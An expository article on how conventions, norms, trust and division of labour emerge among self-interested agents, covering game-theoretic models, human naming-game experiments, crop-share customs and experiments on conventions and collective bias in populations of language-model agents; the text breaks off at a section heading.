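# How social norms, trust and division of labour emerge among self-interested agents, and what this implies for societies of AI agents

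## What norms, trust and division of labour are, and how the models study them

Social norms, trust and the division of labour are forms of order that can arise in a group without anyone planning them. Game theorists, biologists, economists and computer scientists study how this happens by building models in which many agents each pursue their own payoff. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Researchers have since run many of the same games with human volunteers and, more recently, with AI agents, which increasingly deal with one another as well as with people.

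Radford (1945), in *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp*, documented the trade he saw as a prisoner of war in Italy and Germany. His camps usually held between 1,200 and 2,500 prisoners, who received roughly equal rations and Red Cross parcels. At first, non-smokers swapped their cigarettes for chocolate. Within about a month, prisoners were pricing everything in cigarettes, and even non-smokers accepted cigarettes as payment because they could spend them later. Some prisoners also specialised, including laundrymen who charged two cigarettes a garment and a man who knew Urdu and made a living trading with the Sikh prisoners.

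Parts of this economy were designed. The senior British officer's representatives ran a shop with fixed prices, and the camp later tried price controls and a paper currency backed by food. Both worked while supplies were plentiful, but after Red Cross deliveries halved in August 1944, prisoners abandoned the notes and went back to cigarettes. The prisoners had also grown up with money, so they weren't starting from nothing, although Radford insisted that they were responding to immediate needs and not consciously copying the world outside.

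### The terms

Cigarette money was a convention, meaning a shared solution to a coordination problem that each agent wants to follow as long as the others do, even though another solution would also have worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the standard analysis, which the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1969. In a recurring situation, everyone follows some regularity, expects everyone else to follow it, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. If at least all but one follow it, each prefers that everyone does, and each would have had the same preference about some alternative that can't be followed at the same time. Lewis added that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This condition is contested, and evolutionary models don't require it. Some conventions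 may also be less arbitrary than others. Cigarettes were uniform, fairly durable and a convenient size, which made them more likely than jam to become money.

A social norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group maintain by how they react to those who follow it and those who break it. Radford's fellow prisoners, for example, believed that every article had a "just price" and denounced anyone who sold below it. Behaviour can be shared without being a norm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) takes an example from research on animal norms, in which every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same place because it is the only water source. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri instead defines norms by what people believe. In her account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people follow a norm because they both expect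 others to follow it and think that others believe it ought to be followed. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is not a norm by this definition, since few people would stop if they learned that their neighbours had. Researchers still disagree about which definition to apply to machines.

A convention can turn into a norm. Lewis thought this would usually happen, because when breaking a convention goes against everyone's interests, including the offender's own, people tend to reproach or distrust anyone seen doing it. Margaret Gilbert replied that this is only a tendency, and that a group could maintain a convention without ever enforcing it.

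Trust means choosing to depend on another agent that could profit by letting one down. Sam, a trader in Radford's camp, bought sugar rations on Tuesday that the sellers would not receive until Saturday. He paid old customers part of the price in advance, though they could have kept both his cigarettes and the sugar. Reputation is what others believe about an agent because of its past conduct. Sam had a good reputation, and he paid his debts in full even when falling prices ruined him. Division of labour is a stable pattern in which different agents mostly do different tasks, as the camp's laundrymen and traders did.

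In these models, agents are "self-interested" only in the sense that each receives a payoff, a number attached to each outcome, and behaviour in the population shifts towards whatever brings higher payoffs. The agents need not be greedy or even have minds. In biology the payoff is fitness, roughly an individual's expected number of offspring. What it represents in models of culture is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) observes that payoffs work best as a measure of things like money or land, which people always want more of and which an outsider can compare between people.

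"Without central design" means that no agent in the model chooses the collective outcome or can impose it. The modeller still designs a great deal, including which agents meet, what they can see and what rewards each outcome brings.

### Games, payoff tables and equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A two-player game can be written as a table. Suppose Ann and Bob want to have dinner together, can't talk beforehand, and don't care which of two restaurants they go to. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

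| | Bob: Luigi's | Bob: Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Ann and Bob both going to Luigi's is an equilibrium, because whoever left would drop from a payoff of 1 to 0. The same holds at Fabio's. Going to different restaurants is not an equilibrium, because either could gain by moving. There is also a third, worse equilibrium in which each tosses a fair coin and they meet only half the time. The game is symmetrical between the restaurants, so Ann cannot work out where to go from the payoffs alone, and something else has to settle it, such as a habit or an accident of history.

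The donation game poses a different difficulty. One agent can give another a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself. For example, two players might both face this choice at the same time, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1.

| | Bob helps | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Ann refuses** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Bob helps, Ann gets 2 by helping and 3 by refusing. If Bob refuses, she gets −1 by helping and 0 by refusing. In both cases, refusing leaves her better off by 1, the cost of helping. Bob faces the same choice, so both refuse and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had helped. Mutual refusal is the only equilibrium of a single round whenever *b* > *c* > 0 (*Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems*, 2025), so raising the benefit from 3 to 300 would not change the outcome.

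This makes the donation game a social dilemma, meaning that each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate. It is a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game of this kind, in which refusing to cooperate is usually called "defecting". Researchers who study reputation favour the donation game because it has only two parameters. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) adds that in a more general game, conflicts built into the payoffs would be hard to separate from the effect of reputation. For cooperation to survive, the game has to be more than a single encounter between strangers. The partners might meet again, or other people might be watching.

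### How populations change

Classical game theory studies what calculating players would choose. Evolutionary models start with a population whose members already behave in different ways, and track how the mix changes as behaviour with higher payoffs becomes more common. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* says these models assume that people stick to a behaviour until imitation or trial and error changes it, which suits routine choices better than carefully considered ones.

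**Reproduction by payoff.** Agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit their strategy. The standard description is the replicator equation, which *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* gives in this form:

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ* [(*Ax*)*ᵢ* − *x*ᵀ*Ax*]

Here *xᵢ* is the share of the population using strategy *i*, *A* is the payoff table, (*Ax*)*ᵢ* is the average payoff to that strategy in the current population, and *x*ᵀ*Ax* is the average payoff to everyone. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below.

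A version with separate generations is easier to work by hand. Each strategy's new share is its old share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the population's average fitness. In the donation game above, we can start with half the population helping and give everyone a base fitness of 2 so that no total is negative. If pairs meet at random, a helper's expected fitness is 2 + ½(2) + ½(−1) = 2.5, and a refuser's is 2 + ½(3) + ½(0) = 3.5. The average is 3, so the helpers' share in the next generation is 0.5 × 2.5 ÷ 3, or about 42 per cent. Repeating the calculation brings it down to 33 per cent. Selection raises the share of the strategy with the higher payoff at every step, but average fitness falls from 3 to about 2.8 after one generation and is close to 2 when almost nobody helps.

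For this game the replicator equation reduces to d*x*/d*t* = −*c* *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of helpers. The benefit *b* drops out because helpers and refusers are equally likely to meet a helper, and so receive the same help on average. It would reappear in the equation if helpers met other helpers more often than refusers did. In the restaurant game, under the replicator equation, whichever restaurant more than half the population prefers at the start takes over.

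**Imitation.** Agents can also copy others who are doing well, with no births or deaths involved. Each agent occasionally compares its latest payoff with that of a randomly chosen member of the population. If the other did better, the agent switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this rule produces the replicator equation, so the same mathematics can describe both genes and customs. Agents cannot copy a strategy that nobody is using, so under the equation a population made up entirely of helpers would stay that way forever, even if refusing to help gave a higher payoff. Modellers therefore usually add some random experimentation. In *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization*, an agent that revises its strategy picks one at random with a small probability and otherwise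 copies another agent based on success.

**Individual learning.** An agent may learn from its own experience, repeating actions that brought high payoffs and dropping those that did not. It may also work out what other strategies would earn and switch to a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm that two plausible rules of this second kind can fail to eliminate a strategy that is worse than another in every circumstance. The replicator equation always eliminates such a strategy in the long run, provided that every strategy is present at the start. A model's conclusions can therefore depend on how its agents learn as well as on their payoffs.

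### Two kinds of AI agent

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. It typically starts with no useful preference between its actions. After each attempt, it makes lasting changes to stored numbers so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. This is much like individual learning in the models, with the experimenter supplying the payoff.

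A language-model agent is a large language model that is given a text description of a situation, a memory and a set of possible actions, and chooses what to do. In most experiments its parameters stay fixed, so it learns only in the sense that the text it receives changes. In a 2025 experiment on conventions by Ashery and colleagues, for example, each agent saw a record of its own last five interactions, without which it would have retained nothing from them.

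A population of such agents can still evolve, because their written strategies can change while the models stay the same. In 2025, Vallinder and Hughes had groups of twelve agents play a giving game in which each agent wrote its own strategy as a single sentence. The better-scoring half survived each round of selection, and newcomers wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all since superseded.

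Language models are at best approximately self-interested, because they also bring tendencies to the game that the experimenter did not put there. Anagnou and Salge distinguish payoffs stated in the prompt, which matter only while that text is present, from "emulated stakes", which are tendencies inherited from training data to act as though something such as approval or survival mattered. They point to a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues in which models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, often gave up a correct answer when simulated participants all gave the same wrong one, even though they were offered no points for agreeing. The models may simply have treated the majority as evidence, which the study could not rule out. But Bito and colleagues (2026) found that conformity also rose when a vote was named instead of secret, and five of the six models tested showed this kind of sensitivity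 to what others might think.

### What an agent-based model can show

Equations like the replicator equation assume a very large population in which anyone may meet anyone. Researchers relax that assumption with an agent-based model, a computer simulation of many individual agents that follow stated rules. In the early 1990s, Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated a prisoner's dilemma on a square grid, where agents played only their neighbours. Defectors took over when the payoff was 2.8 for defecting against a cooperator and 1.1 for mutual cooperation. When the payoff for defecting was only 1.2, cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely, even though defecting was still the better reply to any single opponent.

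A simulation like this can show that certain rules are enough to produce a pattern, and how far they can change before the pattern disappears, but not that a real custom arose that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a modeller can produce nearly any result with suitable starting conditions and dynamics, and that showing a norm is possible adds little when the norm plainly exists. The useful results are therefore the conditions under which a pattern appears, because experiments can check them. Simulations with language models, by contrast, run the systems people want to understand, but nobody wrote down the rules those agents follow.

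### Three problems

Much of the work on how order emerges addresses one of three problems. One is choosing among equally good rules, as in the restaurant game, where everyone wants to agree but the payoffs favour no particular choice. Another is resisting the temptation to defect, as in the donation game, where everyone can see the better outcome but each player gains by defecting.

The remaining problem is dividing tasks, where agents do best by behaving differently from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a phone call that cuts out, leaving one of the two speakers to call back and pay for the call. They fail to connect if both call, because the line is busy, or if both wait. Suppose the caller gets 1 point, the one who waits gets 2, and both get 0 if they fail to connect. There are two stable solutions, one with each person as the caller. But two identical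 agents with no way to tell their roles apart can only randomise. In equilibrium, each calls back with probability one third, they connect four times in nine, and each averages two thirds of a point, which is less than the 1 point the caller gets in either stable solution.

The same difficulty appears in larger groups. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models, includes a three-player game in which one volunteer is enough to secure a benefit for everyone, but each volunteer gives up part of their own payoff. If players don't randomise, the game's equilibria have exactly one volunteer. If all three volunteered, they would look cooperative, but two of them would be giving up payoff without adding to the benefit.

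## How a population settles on an arbitrary convention

In Lewis's account of convention, Ann and Bob choose between Luigi's and Fabio's according to what each expects the other to do. If she expects to find him at Luigi's, she does best to go there, and if he expects her to reason this way, he does best to go there too. Each meeting gives them both reason to expect the same next time, so the rule needs no outside enforcement.

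A population can settle on a convention without anyone explicitly agreeing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who described two men rowing a boat in time without having exchanged any promises. Lewis wanted an account without agreements partly because people would have needed language to agree on the first words. As Bertrand Russell pointed out, a parliament of "hitherto speechless elders" could hardly have met to decide what to call a cow.

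Lewis also requires participants in a convention to know that another rule would have worked. Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that members of an isolated society might believe their language was the only possible one, and that it would still be a convention. Lewis's account is better at explaining why a convention lasts than which one a large population will reach, whereas evolutionary models follow the process from the start.

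### Adaptive play

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed that a group can learn to coordinate with no common knowledge and only a little rationality. The process, which Young called adaptive play, repeats four steps:

1. Chance picks players from a large population to play the game once.
2. Each player looks at a random sample of what others did over the last *m* periods. Anything older has dropped out of memory.
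3. Each player treats the sample as a forecast and chooses the best reply to it.
4. With a small probability ε, a player chooses at random instead.

The random choices represent inattention, experiments, unusual beliefs and anything else the model omits. The model also assumes that players don't look ahead or try to steer the group. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) defends this assumption as reasonable for large populations, where one person can rarely change the outcome.

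If agents make no errors, they can settle on one place permanently. Once everyone has gone to Luigi's for *m* periods, every sample contains only Luigi's, so everyone keeps going there. Fabio's could have won just as easily, because the outcome depends on chance in the early samples.

If people sometimes make mistakes, no convention is permanent. Enough mistakes close together can make the other restaurant the best reply to the samples people see, and people then switch to it without making a mistake. Over a long enough time, the population visits every convention, and the share of time it spends at each one settles to a fixed value that doesn't depend on where it started. A state is *stochastically stable* if its share stays above zero as the error rate shrinks towards zero. Often only one convention is stochastically stable.

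### Why the worse convention can win

Suppose that two agents choose between conventions A and B, with these payoffs:

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Choose B** | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

Everyone is better off if all choose A. But if a share *p* of the others choose A, an agent gets 4*p* on average from choosing A and 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − *p*, from choosing B. A is the better choice only if 4*p* > 3 − *p*, that is, if more than 60 per cent of the others choose it. An agent with no idea what the others will do, who treats A and B as equally likely, can expect 2 from A and 2.5 from B. Game theorists therefore call B the *risk-dominant* convention.

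The number of mistakes needed to overturn a convention affects how long a population keeps it. Suppose each agent samples eleven past choices. In a population that uses A, five mistaken Bs in a sample are enough to make B the best reply, while in a population that uses B, it takes seven mistaken As to make A the best reply. If each mistake has a probability of 1 in 100, five in a row have a probability of 1 in 10 billion and seven in a row 1 in 100 trillion, so switches from A to B are roughly 10,000 times as common as switches from B to A. If mistakes are ten times rarer, the ratio rises to a million. As mistakes become rarer still, the population spends almost all its time at B, although everyone would prefer A.

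Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published a similar result in the same year. Their agents respond to what the whole population is currently doing rather than to a sample from a longer history. Young (2007), in a dictionary entry on social norms, applies this kind of process to money. Suppose commodity A is worth 4 as a medium of exchange and useless otherwise, while B is worth 1 as money plus 2 as jewellery, regardless of what anyone else uses as money. These values produce the table above. The process favours the commodity with the highest *a* + 2*b*, where *a* is its value as money and *b* its value as jewellery, so it favours B, which scores 5 to A's 4. If neither commodity had any other use, the process would favour the one worth more as money.

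According to Young, this conclusion holds under a wide range of assumptions about how people err. But if leaving A requires a 1-in-10-billion accident, a population may stay there for longer than any real society lasts. Larger samples make the wait longer, since it takes 45 mistakes to dislodge A when people sample 110 past choices. Stochastic stability is therefore a poor guide to what a population will be doing after a hundred rounds, when its starting point may still matter more.

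The wait can be much shorter if people respond only to those near them, as Glenn Ellison showed in 1993. Suppose agents stand in a ring and each plays only its two neighbours. If two adjacent agents switch from A to B by mistake, they and the agents on either side of them each have one neighbour out of two using B, which is enough to make B the best reply. B can then spread around the whole ring, whatever its size.

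### Learning programs and the naming game

Computer scientists took up the problem because they wanted programs that could settle on shared rules without a designer writing each one. In 1997, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied agents that meet at random and follow a rule called "highest cumulative reward". Each agent remembers its recent payoffs and switches to whichever action has earned it the most in total, without predicting what others will do. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that in a simple two-action coordination game, a population using this rule eventually reaches a convention.

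In 2007, Sandip Sen and Stéphane Airiau studied reinforcement-learning agents that learned rules of the road, such as who gives way, solely from their own encounters with randomly chosen members of the population. The populations converged on a shared rule, and a few agents that never changed their behaviour could influence which one.

In these models the options exist from the start. In the naming game, which Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues analysed in 2006, agents invent them, as people do when they coin a word. Baronchelli (2017) gives the use of "spam" for junk email as an example of a social convention. Each agent keeps a list of possible names for one object, and all the lists start empty. In each interaction, a speaker picks a name at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer's list also contains that name, both agents delete every other name. Otherwise,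 the hearer adds it.

The number of names in circulation grows at first because early speakers invent their own. Then successful matches start deleting names faster than failures spread them, and eventually only one is left. How long this takes depends on who can meet whom. If anyone can meet anyone, the number of interactions needed grows roughly as the population to the power of 1.5, so doubling the population multiplies it by about 2.8. On a ring, where agents meet only their neighbours, it grows as the cube, so doubling the population multiplies it by eight. The ring is slower because neighbours quickly form blocks that use different names, and the borders between blocks then drift at random. Researchers have run versions of this game with people and, later, with language models.

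### People naming a face

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited participants online and showed everyone in a group the same photograph of a face. In each round, paired players simultaneously typed a name for the face. A match earned each player 50 cents and a mismatch cost each 25 cents, but balances couldn't fall below zero. Players saw only their own choice and their partner's. They didn't know how many people were in the group and had no incentive to make the whole group agree.

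The experimenters varied who could meet whom in groups of 24. Some players met only their four nearest neighbours on a ring, others met four partners from a random network, and others could meet anyone. Players on the ring did well early on, and in some groups half the pairs matched by round 4. But their success rate never passed 75 per cent in 25 rounds, and no more than 45 per cent of a group used the same name. Players on random networks did no better than those on the ring.

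Groups in which anyone could meet anyone coordinated less well at first, because players had few repeat partners to build a local agreement with. But one name had spread to over 60 per cent of each group by round 12, and everyone was using it by round 20 to 22. The same contrast appeared in groups of 48. One group of 96 with unrestricted mixing also reached full agreement in about the same number of rounds.

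The winning names don't seem to have been ones everybody would have thought of anyway. The results were the same when players had to pick from a list of ten names, shuffled for each player. In the other trials, players proposed more distinct names than there were people in the group. The experiment was too short to show that the ring groups would never have agreed, and the naming game predicts that they eventually would have.

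Local contact slowed agreement here, but in Ellison's ring it speeds up the spread of B. Centola and Baronchelli attribute the difference to the options players had. Earlier work on networks mostly compared two norms with different payoffs, while players in their experiment could invent any number of equally good names. A risk-dominant convention has an advantage wherever it borders another, so the border moves in one direction, but neither of two equally good names has such an advantage.

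Some conventions may be less arbitrary in large groups than in small ones. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola found that separate groups of people dividing unfamiliar things into categories were more likely to arrive at similar categories when the groups were large.

### Overturning a convention

Independent mistakes would take a very long time to dislodge a name that everyone uses. A group of people who deliberately stick to an alternative can do it faster. Earlier estimates of the group size needed ranged from 10 per cent of the population, in simulations of language, to 30 or 40 per cent, in studies of women in organisations.

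Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a committed minority could overturn an established convention, using 194 participants in ten online groups of 20 to 30. Each group first settled on a name for a face as its members interacted in random pairs. The experimenters then added confederates who kept entering a different name whatever their partners did. They divided the ten groups into five pairs. In each pair, confederates made up less than 25 per cent of one group and at least 25 per cent of the other.

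In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the last round. In the other five, adoption reached between 72 and 100 per cent where confederates made up 25 to 27 per cent of the group, and everyone switched where they made up 31 per cent. In one pair of groups, one extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, so these ten groups place the tipping point between those two figures under these conditions.

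A minority can win because people remember a limited number of encounters, and the partners they meet may not be representative of the population. Suppose that a player switches when more than half of their last 12 partners used the new name. If a quarter of the people they meet are committed to the new name and everyone else still uses the old one, the chance of this happening is about 1.4 per cent. If the committed share is 15 per cent, the chance is about 0.07 per cent, roughly 20 times smaller. Each player who switches makes the others more likely to encounter the new name, at least until that player switches back. Above the tipping point, players adopt the new name faster than they abandon it, so it spreads.

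The tipping share therefore depends on memory. When agents remember four encounters, the same quarter of committed partners produces a majority for the new name about 5 per cent of the time, so a smaller minority would be enough. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, the required share was lower when agents remembered fewer than five interactions. It rose with memory, but more and more slowly, and stayed well below half even when agents remembered more than 100.

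Population size made little difference to the required share in simulations of 20 to 100,000 agents, but it affected how sharp the threshold was. In groups of about 24 observed for a short time, chance could move the tipping point anywhere between 20 and 30 per cent. In very large populations it was 24.3 per cent. The researchers used a memory of 12, which they estimated from the participants' behaviour, so the close fit between model and experiment is weaker evidence than an advance prediction would have been.

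They also warn against treating 25 per cent as a universal figure. Their participants had only a financial reason to keep the old name, whereas people may defend a real custom for other reasons. In simulations, giving the agents a bias towards the established convention made the required minority only slightly larger, but that result is about the model rather than people.

### Crop shares in India and Illinois

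Laboratory conventions last for minutes. *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts* (Burke and Young, 2000) examines a much longer-lasting one in sharecropping, where a tenant farms someone else's land and pays with a fixed share of the harvest. In theory, that share should vary with the soil, the tenant's other job prospects and each side's attitude to risk. Yet the paper reports that studies of villages in developing countries, many of them in India, usually find similar contracts within a village, while contracts in different villages can differ substantially. In West Bengal in 1975–76, about two thirds of rice contracts split the crop equally.

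The pattern also appears outside traditional villages. *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (Young and Burke, 2000) examined 935 sharecropping contracts from 1995 in Illinois, where tenants own expensive machinery and may farm over 1,000 acres. In the north, 95 per cent of contracts gave the tenant half the corn. In the south, only 14 per cent did, while 54 per cent gave the tenant two thirds and 31 per cent three fifths. Contracts within a single county were usually the same, even though the best farms were often nearly twice as productive as the worst. The border between the two regions roughly follows the edge of the last major glaciation, and southern soil is poorer on average, which would justify a larger share for tenants there. But southern tenants got the larger share even on soil of equal quality, and even though farm wages were higher in the north.

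Young and Burke explain this pattern with a model in which contracts come up for renewal one at a time. In the version that Young gives in 2015, a contract is more likely to be chosen the higher its score:

(1 − *x*)*s* + γ*n*

Here *x* is the tenant's share, *s* is the farm's expected output, *n* is the number of neighbouring farms with the same share, and γ is the strength of conformity. The first term is the landlord's rent. The tenant must also earn at least as much as other available work would pay. Custom has no effect if γ is zero, but if γ is large enough, even a landlord with unusually good soil will offer the usual share, and the map divides into patches with sudden jumps in the share between them, as in Illinois.

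The data were too limited to estimate γ, and the geographic pattern could have other causes. Better tenants might move to better land and earn their higher incomes there. In that case the best farms should produce even more than their soil predicts, but Burke and Young found that they don't. They calculate that tenants keep about a third of the extra surplus from better soil. Allen and Lueck (2007) argue instead that uniform shares result from the incentives contracts create, and that custom itself needs explaining. Incentives may account for some of the rigidity, but it is harder to see why they alone would favour exact halves, thirds and fifths, or make shares change so abruptly at a regional border.

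### What the models leave out

Real reformers can talk, make promises and organise, but the agents in these models can't. For centuries, Chinese families bound their daughters' feet because they feared that the girls would not otherwise find husbands, and imperial bans failed to stop them. Young recounts Gerry Mackie's argument that the practice collapsed within a generation because reformers founded societies whose members pledged both to leave their daughters' feet unbound and to keep their sons from marrying women with bound feet. The pledges meant that no family had to change alone. A model in which people deviate independently would leave out this coordination and so overestimate how long a harmful convention can survive.

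The models also treat everyone as equally influential. A religious leader or village elder may change a small community's convention by setting an example, although Young notes that prominent people also have the most to lose if nobody follows. Duelling lasted so long partly because the politicians who could have led others to abandon it were also the most exposed to disgrace.

The most serious omission is conflict of interest. Players naming a face don't care which name wins. But suppose Ann prefers Luigi's and Bob prefers Fabio's, so that meeting at one's favourite is worth 2 and meeting at the other place is worth 1. Meeting at either restaurant is still an equilibrium, but each favours one of them. If they randomise separately, as with the dropped phone call, each averages only two thirds of a point. If they can both see the same coin toss and let it decide, they average 1.5. A traffic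 light does the same job for drivers, but in both cases something outside the game has to provide the signal.

Landlords and tenants face this kind of conflict too, since both want a deal but each wants the larger share. The crop-share model largely avoids it by counting the landlord's rent and giving the tenant only a minimum income. Adaptive play can model two groups with opposed preferences. In an example from Young's 2007 entry, the possible contracts pay the two sides 5 and 1, 3 and 3, or 1 and 5, and the process favours the even split. But this result depends on the two sides learning and making mistakes in similar ways, and other models produce conventions that consistently favour one group.

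When interests conflict, some rules that people ordinarily call conventions don't fit Lewis's definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Robert Sugden's example of a dispute over an object that both parties want but neither wants to fight for. "Whoever already has it stands firm, and the other gives way" is a stable rule and a plausible origin for property. But someone who follows it would prefer that other people always gave way, even when those people already had the object.

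## Conventions among language-model agents

The naming game requires only a memory and a choice of words, so language models can play it as well as people. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran it with populations of 24 agents, all copies of the same model.

At each step, two randomly paired agents each chose a "name" from the same ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The model was prompted to say what "Player 1" should choose to maximise that player's own points, given a list of the player's last five interactions with both players' choices and the resulting points. The letters were shuffled each time, so agents could not coordinate by all choosing the first one. The prompt described a two-player game without mentioning a population, so agents had no reason to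 aim for group-wide agreement.

With all four models, the agents settled on a single letter as a shared name. Matches between agents were rare at first, then one letter quickly took over. Populations of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a shared name by round 15, where a round covers the whole population rather than one pair. Llama 2 70B, the least advanced of the four, took longer. Populations of 200 agents needed a similar number of rounds, and agents also converged when they could choose from all 26 letters. Newer models have since replaced these four, which date from 2023 and 2024.

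### A bias that single agents don't show

Some of the ten letters won far more often than others over 20 to 40 runs per model, and the favourites differed between models. The letters were equally good, so each should have won about a tenth of the time.

Agents sometimes prefer certain letters from the start, which could explain why a population favours them. When the whole alphabet was available, populations always settled on A, which individual agents overwhelmingly chose on their first move. Ashery and colleagues also tested agents with no memory of play on the ten-letter list, which left out A. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 still preferred some letters, but Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no detectable preference, even though populations of these two models favoured particular letters. This is collective bias, a preference that a population shows but its members don't show when tested alone.

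To find the source of the bias, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M. On its first move, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. After one interaction, an agent that had matched its partner nearly always repeated its letter, and one that had failed to match nearly always switched to its partner's. Averaged over the four possible histories, the agent chose M 48.7 per cent of the time, still too close to half to count as a bias.

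Agents began to treat the letters differently at their third choice. The table shows how often an agent chose the letter its partner had just used, depending on what had happened in its first two interactions.

| First two interactions | Partner last used M: agent chooses M | Partner last used Q: agent chooses Q |
|---|---|---|
| Match, match | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Mismatch, match | 100% | 99.6% |
| Match, mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
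| Mismatch, mismatch | 84.8% | 45.1% |

The two columns would be the same if the model treated the letters alike, and they nearly are when the last interaction was a match. After a mismatch, agents switch to their partner's letter more often when it is M than when it is Q, and the gap is widest for agents that have failed twice. Their memories contain both letters and no success, so they have little basis for choosing, and some learned difference between the letters probably determines the choice.

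Across all eight histories, M's share is now 56.3 per cent. An agent that plays M is therefore more likely to meet another agent playing M and succeed, and agents stick with what succeeds. Their next partners then see more Ms, until every agent's memory contains only M.

The percentages in the table describe one agent's choices, so the asymmetry already exists in the individual model. A test with an empty memory can't detect it. Interaction between agents produces the mixed histories in which the asymmetry affects their choices, and then amplifies it.

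### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues also started populations in full agreement on one of the two letters and added committed agents that always used the other. In a similar experiment, human groups switched conventions when committed members reached about 25 per cent of the group. Among the language models, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent for Llama 2.

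Much of this variation comes from collective bias. It takes more committed agents to dislodge the letter that a population tends to choose when it starts from scratch than to dislodge the other letter. Llama 3.1 populations that were started in agreement on the less favoured letter abandoned it with no committed agents. The thresholds also depend on how long the experimenters waited. For every model except Llama 3, the minority had to win within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded given more time.

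### Why larger groups are more predictable

Running a language model for every choice is expensive, which limits the size of these experiments. Flint, Aiello and colleagues, a team that includes all three researchers from the earlier study, reduced this expense in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. The researchers gave each history to the model once, recorded the probability of each word, and then simulated agents that chose words using those probabilities. The simulations closely matched populations of live models.

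The experiments used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of words from a test for social stereotypes. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had and sometimes created one where they had none. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The direction also depended on the model. Single agents behaved almost identically across models when choosing between "her" and "his", yet populations of QwQ and Phi-4 favoured "her" while those of GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his".

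Larger groups settled on the favoured word more often. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose from 63 per cent to 72, 98 and then 100 per cent as the population grew. Above some threshold size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That threshold was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White".

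This is because chance differences average out in larger groups. Suppose every agent's first choice is a fair coin toss. In a group of 24, the share choosing a given word will typically be about 10 percentage points away from half. If the word the bias works against gets such a lead, it can fill most agents' memories before a modest bias has time to act. Among 10,000 agents, the typical deviation is only half a percentage point, and even a small, steady bias towards the favoured word will outweigh it.

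For a very large population, Flint and colleagues could replace the simulation with an equation:

d*xₖ*/d*t* = −*xₖ* + Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *xᵢxⱼPₖ*(*i*, *j*)

Here *xₖ* is the share of agents whose memory contains history *k*, and *Pₖ*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with history *i* will have history *k* after meeting one with history *j*. The first term counts agents leaving history *k* and the second counts those arriving. The equation is deterministic and every population starts with empty memories, so all populations follow the same path and end at the same word.

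For some models and word pairs, agreement on either word is stable, so a large population that began with the losing word would keep it. For others, agreement on the losing word can't last. Large Llama populations never settled on either word for two pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more".

A trial with a few dozen agents can therefore show only a mild tendency even when a deployment of thousands would produce the same result every time.

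### Who meets whom

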